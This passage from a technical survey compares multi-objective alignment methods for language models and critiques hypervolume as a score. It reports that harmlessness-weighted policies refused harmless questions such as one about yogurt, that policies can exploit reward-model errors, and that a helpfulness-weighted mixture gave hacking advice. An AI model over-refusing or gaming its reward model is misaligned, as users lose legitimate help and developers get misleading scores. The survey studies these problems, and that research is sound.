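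One of the baselines has the same history in its prompt but earns 1 plus the product of the circuit's own three scores. For the first circuit, the two rewards are identical below the cap, because the hypervolume of one point is that product. They differ once there is something in the history. Suppose the first circuit equals the reference on every score:

| Second circuit | Scores | 1 + product | 1 + contribution |
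|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the first | (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Twice as fast, twice the area | (1, 2, 0.5) | 2 | 1.5 |
| Fails the check | none | 0 | 0 |

Copying a circuit that works is the safest choice when the reward is the product, because a new design gets no more reward and might fail. If the reward is the contribution instead, trying the new design gives a higher average reward than copying if it works more than two thirds of the time.

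Takeshita and colleagues report that when the reward was the product or depended only on passing the check, the models often produced only one distinct circuit in a series of ten. They tested all the rewards on two existing models for circuit code, VeriReason-3B and CodeV-R1-Distil-7B, with 30 trials on each of 45 problems. The next table gives the hypervolume after one circuit and after ten, as a percentage of the hypervolume of the best circuits found by all methods together.

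| Training | 3B, one circuit | 3B, ten circuits | 7B, one circuit | 7B, ten circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the existing model | 13.1 | 19.1 | 23.1 | 38.4 |
| Product, without history | 10.4 | 18.0 | 23.5 | 37.8 |
| Passing only, with history | 15.5 | 19.2 | 28.4 | 33.5 |
| Product, with history | 17.2 | 21.6 | 27.7 | 32.0 |
| Contribution, with history | 22.9 | 32.4 | 26.7 | 43.2 |

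The 7B model shows the effect most clearly. Its first circuit was no better with the contribution reward than with the product, but nine further circuits added 16.5 percentage points instead of 4.3. The gain over the existing model was 4.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 9.0) for the 7B model and 13.3 points (2.1 to 24.8) for the 3B model. Both intervals exclude zero but leave the size of the gain quite uncertain, and they don't account for variation between training runs.

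The contribution reward prevents copying and also requires new circuits to be good in some respect that the earlier ones lack. Takeshita and colleagues tested whether preventing copying was enough by adding an explicit repetition penalty to a baseline. The penalty greatly reduced duplicates, but the hypervolume stayed below that achieved with the contribution reward.

The model trains on progressively longer histories. After each round, the candidate with the largest contribution joins the history for the next, up to a limit of five circuits. The gains continued beyond this limit when the models wrote ten. The developer still has to select problems where the objectives conflict, because if one design is best on every objective, there is no trade-off for the model to learn. Of 889 usable training problems, only 78 had a conflict between area and delay in a sample of candidate circuits, and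 training with histories used only those.

The trained model's advantage shrinks when the models write many independent series of circuits. When Takeshita and colleagues combined the results of 30 trials, the existing 7B model did about as well as the one trained on contributions. The training therefore seems to help the model find a range of good circuits sooner, but it does not clearly extend the range that the 7B model can find. The speed is still useful when each design takes minutes or hours to evaluate.

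### Reward or progress signal

| Method | Points whose volume it measures | Can hypervolume change which outputs training favours? | Weights chosen by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | All outputs sampled from one prompt | Yes | None |
| Song and colleagues | One response, relative to the lowest scores in its group | Yes | Optional exponents |
| Lu and colleagues, multiplier | Average scores of successive checkpoints | No | Required |
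| Li and colleagues, first stage of ParetoPO | The same, with smoothing | No | Required |
| Takeshita and colleagues | A new circuit together with the earlier ones | Yes | None |

The circuit method comes closest to maximising the hypervolume of a set that a user can choose from. The contributions in a series add up to the hypervolume of all its circuits, as long as no reward reaches the cap. Training is greedy because it rewards each circuit only for its own contribution, regardless of how much later circuits can add. *MORL-Prompt* also maximises the volume of a set, but the set only helps users who see many samples. HVO maximises the volume of single responses, which promotes balance within each response but offers no choice between trade-offs.

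The two checkpoint methods use hypervolume only as a progress signal. They could also steer training with it by weighting each objective by how much the new checkpoint's contribution to the hypervolume would grow if that objective improved. With two objectives, those weights are the edge lengths of the staircase. If the buffer held (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) and the current checkpoint scored (0.3, 0.6), the weights would be 0.5 for the first objective and 0.2 for the second, pushing the model towards the wider gap in the front. A checkpoint dominated by an earlier one would have no such weights, so a developer would still need another rule for those steps.

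## Other ways to cover the range of trade-offs

Mukherjee and colleagues compared HaM with separate models trained at a fixed list of weights, five for each task with two objectives. A developer who can train only a few models would do better to choose the weights carefully. The more serious competitors to hypervolume training are recent methods that do this, train one model to handle all weightings, or evolve a varied population of models.

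### A small portfolio for every weighting

*Many Preferences, Few Policies* introduces PALM, which looks for a small set of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for any weights a user might have. Let $F_w(\pi)$ be the weighted sum of a policy's average rewards, minus any KL penalty, and let $\mathrm{opt}(w)$ be its highest attainable value. PALM bounds $\mathrm{opt}(w)$ from below and above without training at $w$. Computing $F_w$ for an existing policy gives a lower bound. Known optima at other weights give an upper bound because $\mathrm{opt}$ is convex. For a fixed policy, $F_w$ is a linear function of $w$ plus a constant, and $\mathrm{opt}$ is the maximum of these functions. Between two weight vectors, $\mathrm{opt}$ therefore cannot rise above the straight line that joins its values there.

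Suppose a policy scoring (0.9, 0.1) is best when all the weight is on the first objective, and one scoring (0.1, 0.9) is best when all of it is on the second. With equal weights, both have a weighted sum of 0.5, while the best possible sum is at most 0.9. A much better policy might exist, so the developer trains one at equal weights, and it scores (0.7, 0.7). At weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the best of the three policies has a weighted sum of 0.7, and the upper bound is now halfway between 0.9 and 0.7, at 0.8. The set therefore achieves at least 87.5% of the best possible sum there, without any training at those weights. No other weights give a worse ratio, so a developer who accepts a loss of up to 12.5% can stop after three training runs.

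PALM applies this reasoning to a grid of weight vectors. The grid spacing is proportional to the weights, except near zero, where a proportional grid would need infinitely many points. At each step, PALM trains a policy at the grid point with the largest possible shortfall, and it stops when the bounds show that every point is close enough to its optimum. It then discards redundant policies.

The developer sets a relative tolerance $\mu$ and an absolute tolerance $\alpha$. For every weight vector $w$, the final portfolio contains a policy with

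$$F_w(\pi) \;\ge\; (1 - 2\mu)\,\mathrm{opt}(w) \;-\; \big(3J\alpha R_{\max} + 2\mu f_{\max}\big),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest total size of a policy's average rewards and $f_{\max}$ is the largest penalty. The portfolio has at most $J\big(2 + \tfrac{6}{\mu}\log\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\big)^{J-1}$ policies. With $\mu = 0.05$, $\alpha = 0.01$ and no penalty, two objectives give a loss of at most 10% plus $0.06\,R_{\max}$, but the size limit is about 1,100 policies. With three objectives, it is over 900,000. The guarantee also assumes that each training run finds the optimum for its weights. If the runs fall short by a known amount, that amount adds to the error.

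In practice, the search stops far earlier:

| Task | Objectives | Grid points | Policies obtained | Policies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and helpful answers to mathematics problems | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Better and safer answers | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Helpful, harmless and humorous answers | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer, a set of general requests | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

For the first and last tasks, each policy was a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B. For the other two, each policy mixed the outputs of existing models during generation, which needed no further training.

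The experiments compared PALM's portfolios with equally large ones from evenly spaced or random weights, and measured the worst loss over a set of test weights. PALM's worst percentage loss was the lowest, or about equal to the lowest, in every configuration, but its worst absolute loss was not always the lowest for small portfolios. PALM can also need more training runs for a portfolio of the same size. On the mathematics task, it trained at least six policies to keep three, while evenly spaced weights needed only three runs. In a fairer test, an evenly spaced grid was used with the same search and pruning and a similar number of runs. It generally did worse than PALM's grid, so PALM's grid seems to help.

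Evenly spaced weights can produce models that respond almost identically. For example, when asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, the model with equal weights gave almost the same response as the model with all its weight on safety. PALM chose weights of about 0.70 and 0.30 for its third policy, whose response differed from those of the policies at the two extremes.

PALM does not use hypervolume in its selection rule or theory, and maximising hypervolume can produce a different set of policies. On the earlier straight front from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.2), at least one of the two end policies is optimal for any weighting, so PALM would discard anything between them. Maximising the hypervolume of three policies from a reference point of (0, 0) instead puts one at (0.5, 0.5). PALM's choice is right for users whose preferences are weighted sums of the objectives. With only PALM's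 two policies, a user who wants a balanced model would have to alternate between them, which balances the average scores but not the individual responses.

### Spacing policies evenly along the front

*SURF* chooses weights according to where the resulting policies end up. Equal steps in the weights rarely produce equal steps along the front. For a single prompt with two objectives and a KL penalty, the paper derives how fast the vector of penalised rewards moves as the first objective's weight $w$ increases. The formula amounts to

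$$v(w) = \frac{\sqrt{w^2 + (1-w)^2}}{\beta}\; \mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_w}\big(r_1(y) - r_2(y)\big).$$

The vector moves quickly as $w$ changes when the policy splits its probability between responses that favour different objectives. For the earlier responses A, B and C, with a uniform starting policy and $\beta = 0.1$, the speed is about 3.5 at $w = 0.5$ and 0.4 at $w = 0.8$. Evenly spaced weights would therefore crowd the policies near the two ends and leave a gap in the middle.

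A trained network has no such formula, so SURF estimates the speed as it goes:

1. Train policies at evenly spaced weights for a while.
2. Measure the distance between the reward vectors of neighbouring policies, and add these up to find what fraction of the front lies below each weight.
3. Work backwards from equal fractions to new weights.
4. Continue training each policy with its new weights, and repeat.

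Suppose the weights are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the distances between neighbouring points on the front are 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Weights from 0 to 0.25 cover 10% of the front, while those from 0.25 to 0.5 cover 50%. Linear interpolation between the measurements gives equal spacing at weights of 0, 0.325, 0.45, 0.625 and 1. SURF instead fits a smooth curve and moves the weights only part of the way in each round, because the measurements are noisy.

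The accompanying theorem covers linear weights and two objectives. It assumes that the problem has a convex form in suitable variables, that the solution changes smoothly with the weight, and that training approaches the best solution at a known rate. Under these assumptions, the error in the estimated positions shrinks geometrically to a floor proportional to $1/N^2$, where $N$ is the number of gaps between policies. A network with limited capacity may not meet these assumptions.

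On a front that bends inwards throughout, linear weights find only the two end points, however the weights are spaced. For two test fronts of this kind, the experiments used weighted Tchebycheff scores instead of linear ones, and SURF still made the spacing more even.

The language-model experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to summarise Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and another for faithfulness. SURF and evenly spaced weights had the same training budget per policy. The ranges are standard deviations over ten batches of 64 prompts:

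| Measure | Even weights | SURF |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 3.76 ± 0.31 | 4.03 ± 0.35 |
| Variation in gaps (standard deviation divided by mean) | 0.65 ± 0.12 | 0.30 ± 0.17 |
| Largest gap divided by smallest | 5.9 ± 1.2 | 2.9 ± 5.4 |

The spacing clearly improved on the second measure, but the gain in hypervolume is smaller than its standard deviation. The ranges do not include variation between training runs.

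SURF uses hypervolume only for evaluation. In Fishwood, a small game about dividing time between fishing and collecting wood, SURF reduced the variation in the gaps between solutions from 0.19 to 0.03, while the hypervolume stayed at about 0.24. Evenly spaced solutions can still be poor. In the submarine game mentioned earlier, rewarded soups produced solutions that were almost perfectly spaced but lay below the front.

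On the front $y = 1 - x^2$, with helpfulness on the horizontal axis, even spacing puts 17.6% of a large set of policies in the first quarter of the helpfulness range, compared with 12.5% for hypervolume maximisation. Multiplying the harmlessness reward by 10 lowers the share under even spacing to 6.9% but doesn't change the share under hypervolume maximisation. A developer therefore needs a sensible scale for each reward when using SURF, and a sensible zero when using hypervolume maximisation.

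### One model that takes the weights as input

Both PALM and SURF leave the developer with several models to store. MAESTRO, from *Which Preferences to Train On?*, is a single model that takes the weight of each objective from its prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, each prompt comes with randomly drawn weights, which are used to combine the response's rewards on the objectives into a weighted sum.

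A real model has limited capacity and training steps, so it learns some regions of weights better than others, and the distribution of weights used in training affects which ones. With unlimited capacity, a model could learn the best policy for each weight vector separately, and the distribution would hardly matter as long as every region came up sometimes. Training with a distribution concentrated on balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness but shrank the front for humour and helpfulness. Drawing more extreme weights restored that front. Earlier single-model methods fix the distribution in advance, and one of them, MO-ODPO, tunes it by trying several settings.

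MAESTRO adjusts the distribution during training. Its objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \inf_{p \in \mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\Big[\sum_j w_j\, R_j\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid w)\big)\Big],$$

where $p$ is a distribution over weights and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of distributions that the adversary may choose. These are Dirichlet distributions, a standard family for random weights that add up to 1, with one parameter per objective. Before each update of the model, the algorithm samples some responses and checks which weights went with low rewards. If prompts that stressed harmlessness scored below average, it raises the harmlessness parameter, and the next batch will stress harmlessness more often.

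The Dirichlet family is easy to update but coarse. With two objectives, a Dirichlet distribution can favour one region of weights or both ends, but it cannot concentrate on weights of 0.3 and 0.7 while avoiding 0.5. The objective also fails to distinguish weights for which the model does badly from weights for which no model could score well. If helpfulness can reach 0.9 but harmlessness only 0.6, the adversary will keep emphasising harmlessness even after the model has reached 0.6, unless the rewards have first been put on comparable scales. MAESTRO adjusts the rewards within each batch, which may reduce this problem. Measuring the shortfall from the best attainable weighted sum, as PALM does, would address it more directly, but that requires estimating the best sum for each weighting.

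On dialogue, safety and summarisation tasks with up to three objectives, MAESTRO reportedly had the best front in most cases. Training took 8.95 GPU hours, less than half as many as any alternative and about a tenth as many as training a model for each preference. The theory gives a weaker assurance than PALM's. If the one model is close to the optimum for every weight vector, its policies are close to the front wherever all the weights are positive, but there is no guarantee that training will produce such a model.

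Hypervolume is not used in the training objective or in the rule for updating the distribution. Users still have to express their preferences as weights, which was the original complaint about weighted sums. This is less of a problem here, because a user who dislikes a response can change the weights and see a new one within seconds.

### Evolving a population

Evolutionary methods keep many solutions at once and compare their reward vectors directly, so they can use hypervolume as their selection rule. EvoPref, by Guo and colleagues, instead selects by dominance and distance, as the older algorithm NSGA-II does. Its archive divides each of the three reward scales into ten parts, which makes 1,000 cells, and keeps one adapter in each cell the search reaches. EvoPref also uses archived adapters as parents for new ones, which brings neglected trade-offs back into the search.

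EvoPref's median coverage of the prompt clusters was 82.5%, versus 70.0% for ORPO, a method that trains one model directly on human comparisons. Their scores on RewardBench, a general preference test, were nearly the same, at 75.5% for EvoPref and 75.0% for ORPO. EvoPref's main benefit is therefore variety, as expected when a large archive is compared with a single model.

Guo and colleagues also offer a formula for the expected coverage, which they present as motivation and not as a formal guarantee. It puts the share of distinct preference modes found at no less than

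$$1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{32 \times 50}{1000\,c}\right)$$

for 32 adapters, 50 generations and 1,000 cells, where $c$ is the average number of cells per mode. With their value of $c \approx 4$, they say that this predicts about 80%, close to the 82.4% they observed. In fact it gives 33%. Getting 80% would require $c = 1$, so the agreement with the experiment is no evidence for the theory.

Hypervolume has a larger role in *Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026). The method first trains one LoRA adapter, or expert, for each objective and freezes it. A small gating network then sets how much each expert contributes at every layer of the transformer, based on the text so far. The mixture can therefore change from prompt to prompt, whereas rewarded soups use one fixed mixture throughout. Only the gates are evolved. The method keeps 20 of them for two objectives and 40 for three,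 and tests each generation on fresh prompts so that a gate cannot survive for long by luck. Selection starts from an empty set and repeatedly adds the gate with the largest hypervolume contribution, measured from a reference point of −0.1 on every normalised reward.

A user then states weights, and the system picks the gate with the best score under either a weighted sum or a Tchebycheff measure. With all the weight on helpfulness, the system gave operational advice in response to a question about hacking a computer network. With equal weights, it refused and pointed to legitimate security resources, and with all the weight on safety, it only refused. Kong and colleagues warn that anyone who has the experts and the gates could select a less safe configuration with little effort.

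They tested the method on Llama 2 7B with three tasks. It had the largest hypervolume and the best utility scores of the methods that let users change the trade-off without retraining. Training a separate model for each weighting still did better on the assistant task, because a gate can only produce behaviour that some combination of the frozen experts can produce. Most competing methods had only one training run.

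To isolate the effect of hypervolume, Kong and colleagues replaced it with NSGA-II's distance rule and kept everything else the same. The results were close to the full method's. They describe the full method's advantage as slight over most of the front in one passage and as consistent in another. Using one mixture for all layers worsened the results far more. Similarly, EvoPref without its archive had a slightly lower hypervolume than SMS-EMOA, which selects by hypervolume contribution. Both comparisons suggest that selecting by hypervolume helps a little, and that the design of the models or the archive matters more.

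*Evolutionary Soups* also includes a theorem guaranteeing that each selected set has at least 63% of the best hypervolume available from the current candidates, which is the usual guarantee for greedy selection. Contrary to the same theorem, the selection rule as described can reduce the hypervolume on a given batch of prompts. Suppose the two current gates score (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3), which together cover an area of 0.333 above (0, 0). If a new gate scores (0.5, 0.5), the greedy rule takes it first, because its area of 0.25 exceeds the 0.222 of either old gate. Adding one old gate brings the total to only 0.306. SMS-EMOA avoids this loss because it can always discard the new candidate and keep the old population.

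### Comparison with joint hypervolume training

| Method | What the developer specifies beforehand | Models trained | Coverage guarantee | How a user gets a trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaM | Number of policies, and the constant that sets the reference point | Several heads on one transformer | None for the trained policies | Compares the heads and picks one |
| PALM | Tolerances and reward scales | 6–14 policies in the tests, of which 3–6 remained | Near-optimal weighted sum for every weighting, if training finds the optima | States weights, or compares the policies |
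| SURF | Number of policies and reward scales | One per position on the front | Even spacing for two objectives, under strong conditions | Picks a position on the front |
| MAESTRO | Family of weight distributions and reward scales | One | None unless the model is near-optimal for every weighting | Writes weights in the prompt |
| EvoPref | Population size and archive grid | 32 adapters per generation | None | Picks an adapter from the archive |
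| Evolutionary Soups | Population size and reference point | One expert per objective, then 20 or 40 small gates | 63% of the hypervolume available at each selection | States weights, and the system picks a gate |

PALM has the most useful guarantee for someone who thinks of trade-offs as weights, and MAESTRO is the simplest to deploy. HaM is attractive because it finds several policies in one joint run without the developer listing any weights, but SURF and PALM don't need such a list either.

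No published head-to-head test establishes whether any of these methods is better than HaM. PALM, SURF, EvoPref and Evolutionary Soups do not include HaM among their baselines, and MAESTRO's table of existing methods omits it too. Their scores are not directly comparable with HaM's, because HaM used OPT models from 2022 and the others used later models, different rewards and different budgets.

A direct test would start every method from the same base model, give each the same total computation and number of final policies, and score every policy on all the test prompts. A version of SURF or PALM could also train its policies as heads on a shared transformer, so that the comparison with HaM would isolate the choice of objective.

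## Hypervolume as a score for comparing methods

A test like this needs a score for each set of policies, and alignment papers often use hypervolume as that score even when they don't train with it. In *MoMHa*, Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026) had a coding agent rewrite the program that surrounds a language model, guided by a weighted sum of accuracy, safety and token savings. They reported a hypervolume of 0.481 for the result, compared with 0.362 for an earlier system that searched only for accuracy. The 0.362 is the earlier system's volume measured by itself, and the other variants already covered all of it.

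If neither of two sets weakly dominates the other, their ranking by hypervolume depends on the reference point, the number of policies and the reward models that score them.

### One policy against eleven

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, trained a single model that reads the user's weights from its prompt. Their method, MOC (Multi-Objective Control), maximises the weighted sum of the rewards but also penalises the model when its average rewards, after rescaling, are too far from the weights themselves. They gave these hypervolumes for Llama 2 7B:

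| Objectives | MOC | RiC | MORLHF | Rewarded soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour, helpfulness | 14.176 | 6.692 | 6.769 | 6.100 |
| Harmlessness, helpfulness | 10.220 | 9.257 | 9.047 | 8.905 |

MORLHF had five weightings, while the other methods had eleven. In a further comparison on harmlessness and helpfulness, MODPO scored only 3.745. He and colleagues had trained it for equal weights alone because of the cost, so the comparison is between one policy and eleven.

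On the straight front from (0, 1) to (1, 0), with the reference point at (0, 0), the best single policy covers an area of 0.25, the best five cover 0.417 and the best eleven cover 0.458. Eleven policies score 83% more than one and 10% more than five, although every policy is Pareto-optimal. With the reference point at (−1, −1), these differences shrink to 53% and 2%.

MOC's score is 2.7 times MODPO's, a larger gap than in either example, so MODPO may well be the weaker method. But hypervolume cannot separate MODPO's quality from its handicap, whereas comparing the two methods' rewards at equal weights would. MOC's 13% lead over MORLHF on harmlessness and helpfulness is close to what eleven policies can gain over five even if they are no better. Its lead on humour and helpfulness is far too large to be explained by the number of policies.

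The size of that lead is still hard to interpret. He et al. give a reference point, (−3, −3), only for a test with weightings that MOC had not seen in training. On humour and helpfulness, MOC scored between 17.0 and 19.7 in that test and RiC between 16.3 and 16.7, so MOC's lead was 2% to 21%. In the main results, MOC's score was more than twice RiC's.

He and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of results because the new weightings do not cover the whole front. Incomplete coverage would explain lower scores, but RiC's score rose from 6.7 to more than 16. A different reference point could explain this rise, but no single shift seems to also fit the other pair of objectives, where RiC's score hardly changed.

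Hypervolume also does not measure whether a model follows the preference weights it is given. If a model gave its most helpful responses to users who asked for harmlessness, and its most harmless responses to users who asked for helpfulness, its hypervolume would stay the same. He et al. therefore also report Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the rewards follow the same order as the weights. MOC and MORLHF scored 1.00 on both pairs, and RiC scored 0.78 and 0.91.

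### How a poor competitor can change the ranking

*Which Preferences to Train On?* sets its reference point on each objective by taking the lowest average reward of any compared method at any weighting, then subtracting a tenth of the range. This keeps every policy above the reference point but makes each method's score depend on which other methods are compared.

Suppose method P offers policies with rewards of (5, 6) and (6, 5), and method Q offers (0, 10) and (10, 0). The lowest reward is 0 and the range is 10, so the reference point is (−1, −1). Adding method S, whose only policy scores (−10, −10), increases the range to 20 and moves the reference point to (−12, −12).

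| Methods compared | Reference point | P's hypervolume | Q's hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | (−1, −1) | 48 | 21 |
| P, Q and S | (−12, −12) | 323 | 384 |

P had more than twice Q's score, and now Q leads by 19%, although neither method has changed.

The reason is simple. Let $X$ and $Y$ be a set's highest scores on the two objectives, and $\mathrm{HV}_0$ its area above (0, 0). If no score is negative, moving the reference point to $(-R, -R)$ changes the area to

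$$\mathrm{HV}_R = \mathrm{HV}_0 + R\,(X + Y) + R^2.$$

For P, $\mathrm{HV}_0$ is 35 and $X + Y$ is 12. For Q, they are 0 and 20. Q ranks above P once $R$ exceeds 35/8, or about 4.4. With a very distant reference point, the ranking depends almost entirely on each method's best score on each objective and hardly at all on compromises between objectives.

Such a reversal is possible only because neither set dominates the other, and a plot of the two fronts would show this.

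Other scores can also disagree with hypervolume. *Which Preferences to Train On?* also reports the inner product, which is the weighted sum of a model's rewards, averaged over the requested weightings. On summarisation, Panacea, another model that adapts to the user's weights, had the lowest hypervolume of five methods (0.790) but the highest inner product (0.670). Its weighted sum averaged about 2.5 at its best weighting and −0.6 at its worst, the most extreme values of any method. A very good result at one weighting can make up for a bad one at another in an average, but does so less easily in hypervolume, because a small gain on one objective makes the whole box thin.

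### Measuring from the base model

*APEX* (2026) applies multi-objective training to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model. The method changes the weights on four rewards during training. One reward measures how accurately software can read text in the image. Of the others, PickScore estimates human preference, DeQA estimates freedom from visual flaws, and an aesthetic score estimates beauty. For each trained model, the paper divides the scores by fixed constants and reports the product of the gains over the base model. This product is the hypervolume of a single point, with the base model as the reference point.

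The last column in the table uses the same published scores and constants but measures from zero.

| Model | Text accuracy | PickScore | DeQA | Aesthetic | Volume above base model (× 10⁻⁵) | Volume above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.59 | 21.72 | 4.07 | 5.39 | – | 0.216 |
| Trained on text accuracy only | 0.92 | 22.44 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0 | 0.343 |
| Trained on PickScore only | 0.69 | 23.53 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.11 | 0.312 |
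| Equal fixed weights | 0.88 | 22.62 | 4.24 | 5.51 | 0.41 | 0.358 |
| APEX | 0.83 | 23.03 | 4.42 | 5.92 | 4.49 | 0.385 |

APEX comes first in both columns, but the order of the other three models depends on the reference point. Training on PickScore alone beats training on all four rewards with equal weights when hypervolume is measured from the base model, but it comes last of the trained models when hypervolume is measured from zero. The model trained on text accuracy has zero hypervolume relative to the base model because it lost 0.01 points on DeQA and 0.07 on the aesthetic score.

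The size of APEX's lead changes even more. Its hypervolume is 10.9 times that of equal weights when measured from the base model, but only 8% larger when measured from zero. Most of the 10.9-fold difference comes from the aesthetic score, which rose by 0.53 points with APEX and 0.12 with equal weights. If equal weights had scored 5.45 on aesthetics instead of 5.51, the ratio would have been about 22.

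Both reference points are valid, and the base model is a sensible choice for someone who wants every quality to improve. But this comparison includes only one model per method, so the score measures overall improvement and cannot show whether a method offers a variety of trade-offs.

*APEX* also reports the hypervolume of ten checkpoints from each run, using the scores early in training as the reference point. APEX's hypervolume is 3.2 times that of equal weights. This measure reflects some variety, but only among successive checkpoints of a single run, and users will normally get only the final model.

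### The best of many noisy points

A policy's measured rewards are averages over a limited number of prompts, so they contain some error. Suppose a method produces several identical policies whose true average rewards are (0.5, 0.5), and each measured reward is independently 0.05 too high or too low, with equal probability. With the reference point at (0, 0), the true hypervolume is 0.25 however many copies there are.

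| Identical policies | Average measured area |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.297 |
| 11 | 0.302 |

Eleven copies score 21% too high on average. A lucky measurement pushes the front outwards, but an unlucky one is dominated by other points and leaves the front unchanged, so the errors do not cancel. A method can therefore score higher by offering more policies or having noisier measurements. HaM's plots are especially prone to this because they contain many points, each based on few prompts.

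The inner product does not have this bias, because it counts every policy at the weights the user requested, whether or not the measurement was lucky.

More test prompts reduce the error. It also helps to choose policies on one set of examples and score them on another, as Mukherjee and Tanjim did, so that luck in the search doesn't carry over into the final scores. Their agent tried about 100 programs per task type and compared them on 50 examples, and the final scores came from 50 others. With only 50 examples, though, an accuracy near 50% would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

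Averaging the hypervolumes from several small evaluations would not remove the bias, because each one is too high. It is better to average each policy's rewards over all the test prompts and then compute one hypervolume.

Variation between training runs is a separate source of error. *Which Preferences to Train On?* reports means and standard deviations over five random seeds. On harmlessness and helpfulness with the BeaverTails dataset, MAESTRO scored 10.59 ± 0.22, clearly above the 9.48 ± 0.11 of the best competitor, Bone Soups, which merges several trained models. On summarisation, the scores were 1.478 ± 0.111 and 1.470 ± 0.026, which is a tie, although the paper counts MAESTRO as having the highest hypervolume.

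The summarisation result is also weak evidence about coverage because the two objectives hardly conflict. The reward models for summary quality and faithfulness ranked 43.6% of response pairs in the same order, compared with 26% for harmlessness and helpfulness and the 50% expected from two unrelated scores. With little trade-off to cover, the hypervolume mainly measured general quality.

Removing any one of the three factors that set APEX's weights lowered the hypervolume by 10% to 15%, but APEX reports only single runs, so we cannot tell how much of that drop was due to chance.

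### When training and testing share a reward model

Training can push a policy towards responses that a reward model overrates. If the same reward model is also used to score the test responses, the hypervolume rises even if the policy has not improved.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* reports that policies trained on prompts from Anthropic's preference dataset with heavy weights on harmlessness refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model used in training rewarded these refusals, but a different one penalised them. Under the new scorers, the harmlessness-heavy half of every method's front got worse on both objectives.

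The same test changed the comparison between methods. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but RiC's front fell well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning. This is unsurprising, since RiC learns to match the scores of particular reward models. MAESTRO also stayed ahead on BeaverTails, which gives a cleaner comparison because its prompts really are harmful and a refusal is often the right response.

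He and colleagues trained and tested MOC with the same reward models, on prompts from the same Anthropic dataset. Unnecessary refusals may therefore have raised their harmlessness scores too, possibly by different amounts for different methods.

Their humour scores need similar caution. *Which Preferences to Train On?* uses the same classifier and describes it as favouring short, casual replies over long explanations. In one published example with all the weight on humour, a user asks how to get close to a crocodile, and MOC recommends wearing a really big hat. MOC's largest lead over RiC is on humour and helpfulness, and some of that lead may reflect a casual style more than wit.

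A held-out reward model, one not used in training, makes such errors easier to find. It can still have the same errors, particularly if it was trained on the same human comparisons. Human ratings would be stronger evidence, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

### What a paper should report

The average reward vector of every policy is the most useful thing a paper can publish alongside its hypervolume. For eleven weightings, that is a table of eleven rows per method. Readers can then recompute the score from another reference point, as with the APEX results above. They can also plot the vectors to see whether the fronts cross and whether a method offers a range of trade-offs or several policies with much the same trade-off.

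The paper should give the reference point as numbers and explain how the rewards were rescaled. If the reference point depends on the worst result in the comparison, other researchers cannot add a method without recalculating every score. A fixed point, such as the base model's rewards minus a stated margin, avoids this. Reporting the ranking at a second, more distant point would show whether the ranking depends on the choice of reference point.

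A comparison should use the same number of policies from each method. When one method takes too much compute to train that many, the comparison can use fewer policies from the others. For example, He and colleagues could have compared MORLHF with MOC at the same five weightings without further training.

Each method also needs several training runs, and held-out reward models should score the results. If the budget doesn't allow this for every method, the two or three highest-scoring methods matter most.

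Ratios between hypervolumes are best left out of comparisons between methods, because a reference point just below the weaker method's scores can make the ratio almost arbitrarily large.

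## Trade-offs that hypervolume represents badly or not at all

Careful reporting makes hypervolumes easier to compare, but a developer may want something that the volume does not express. Suppose a company will not release an assistant whose harmlessness averages below 0.3, and wants the most helpful assistant that passes. It has three candidates:

| Candidate | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Volume from (0, 0) | Volume from (0, 0.3) |
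|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.180 | 0 |
| Cautious | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.168 | 0.084 |
| Borderline | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.279 | 0.009 |

With the reference point at zero, Bold has a larger hypervolume than Cautious, although the company would never release Bold. Raising the harmlessness reference to 0.3 excludes Bold, but it also ranks Cautious far above Borderline, the candidate the company wants. Borderline's harmlessness of 0.31 is good enough for the company, but the hypervolume multiplies its helpfulness by only 0.01, its margin above the reference.

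A weight function over the reward space can correct the ranking. If all the weight lies in a thin strip between harmlessness 0.30 and 0.31, every policy that reaches 0.31 has a weighted volume proportional to its helpfulness, and Borderline ranks first. But further gains in harmlessness then add no volume, and one policy is enough to fill the strip, so there is little reason to use hypervolume.

The raised reference point also causes trouble in training. Bold and every policy close to it have zero volume, so Bold has no gradient to raise its harmlessness to the floor. A developer could train on harmlessness alone until the policy passes 0.3, then switch to hypervolume. A weighted sum always provides a gradient, but it cannot guarantee a floor either, because the harmlessness that a given weight produces depends on which policies training can reach.

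### Floors as constraints

Constrained training states the floor directly. With a floor $b$ on harmlessness, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\; R_{\text{help}}(\pi) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad R_{\text{harmless}}(\pi) \ge b.$$

The standard solution, as *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* describes it, adds $\lambda\,(R_{\text{harmless}} - b)$ to the objective and alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the multiplier $\lambda$:

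$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda - \eta\,(R_{\text{harmless}} - b)\}.$$

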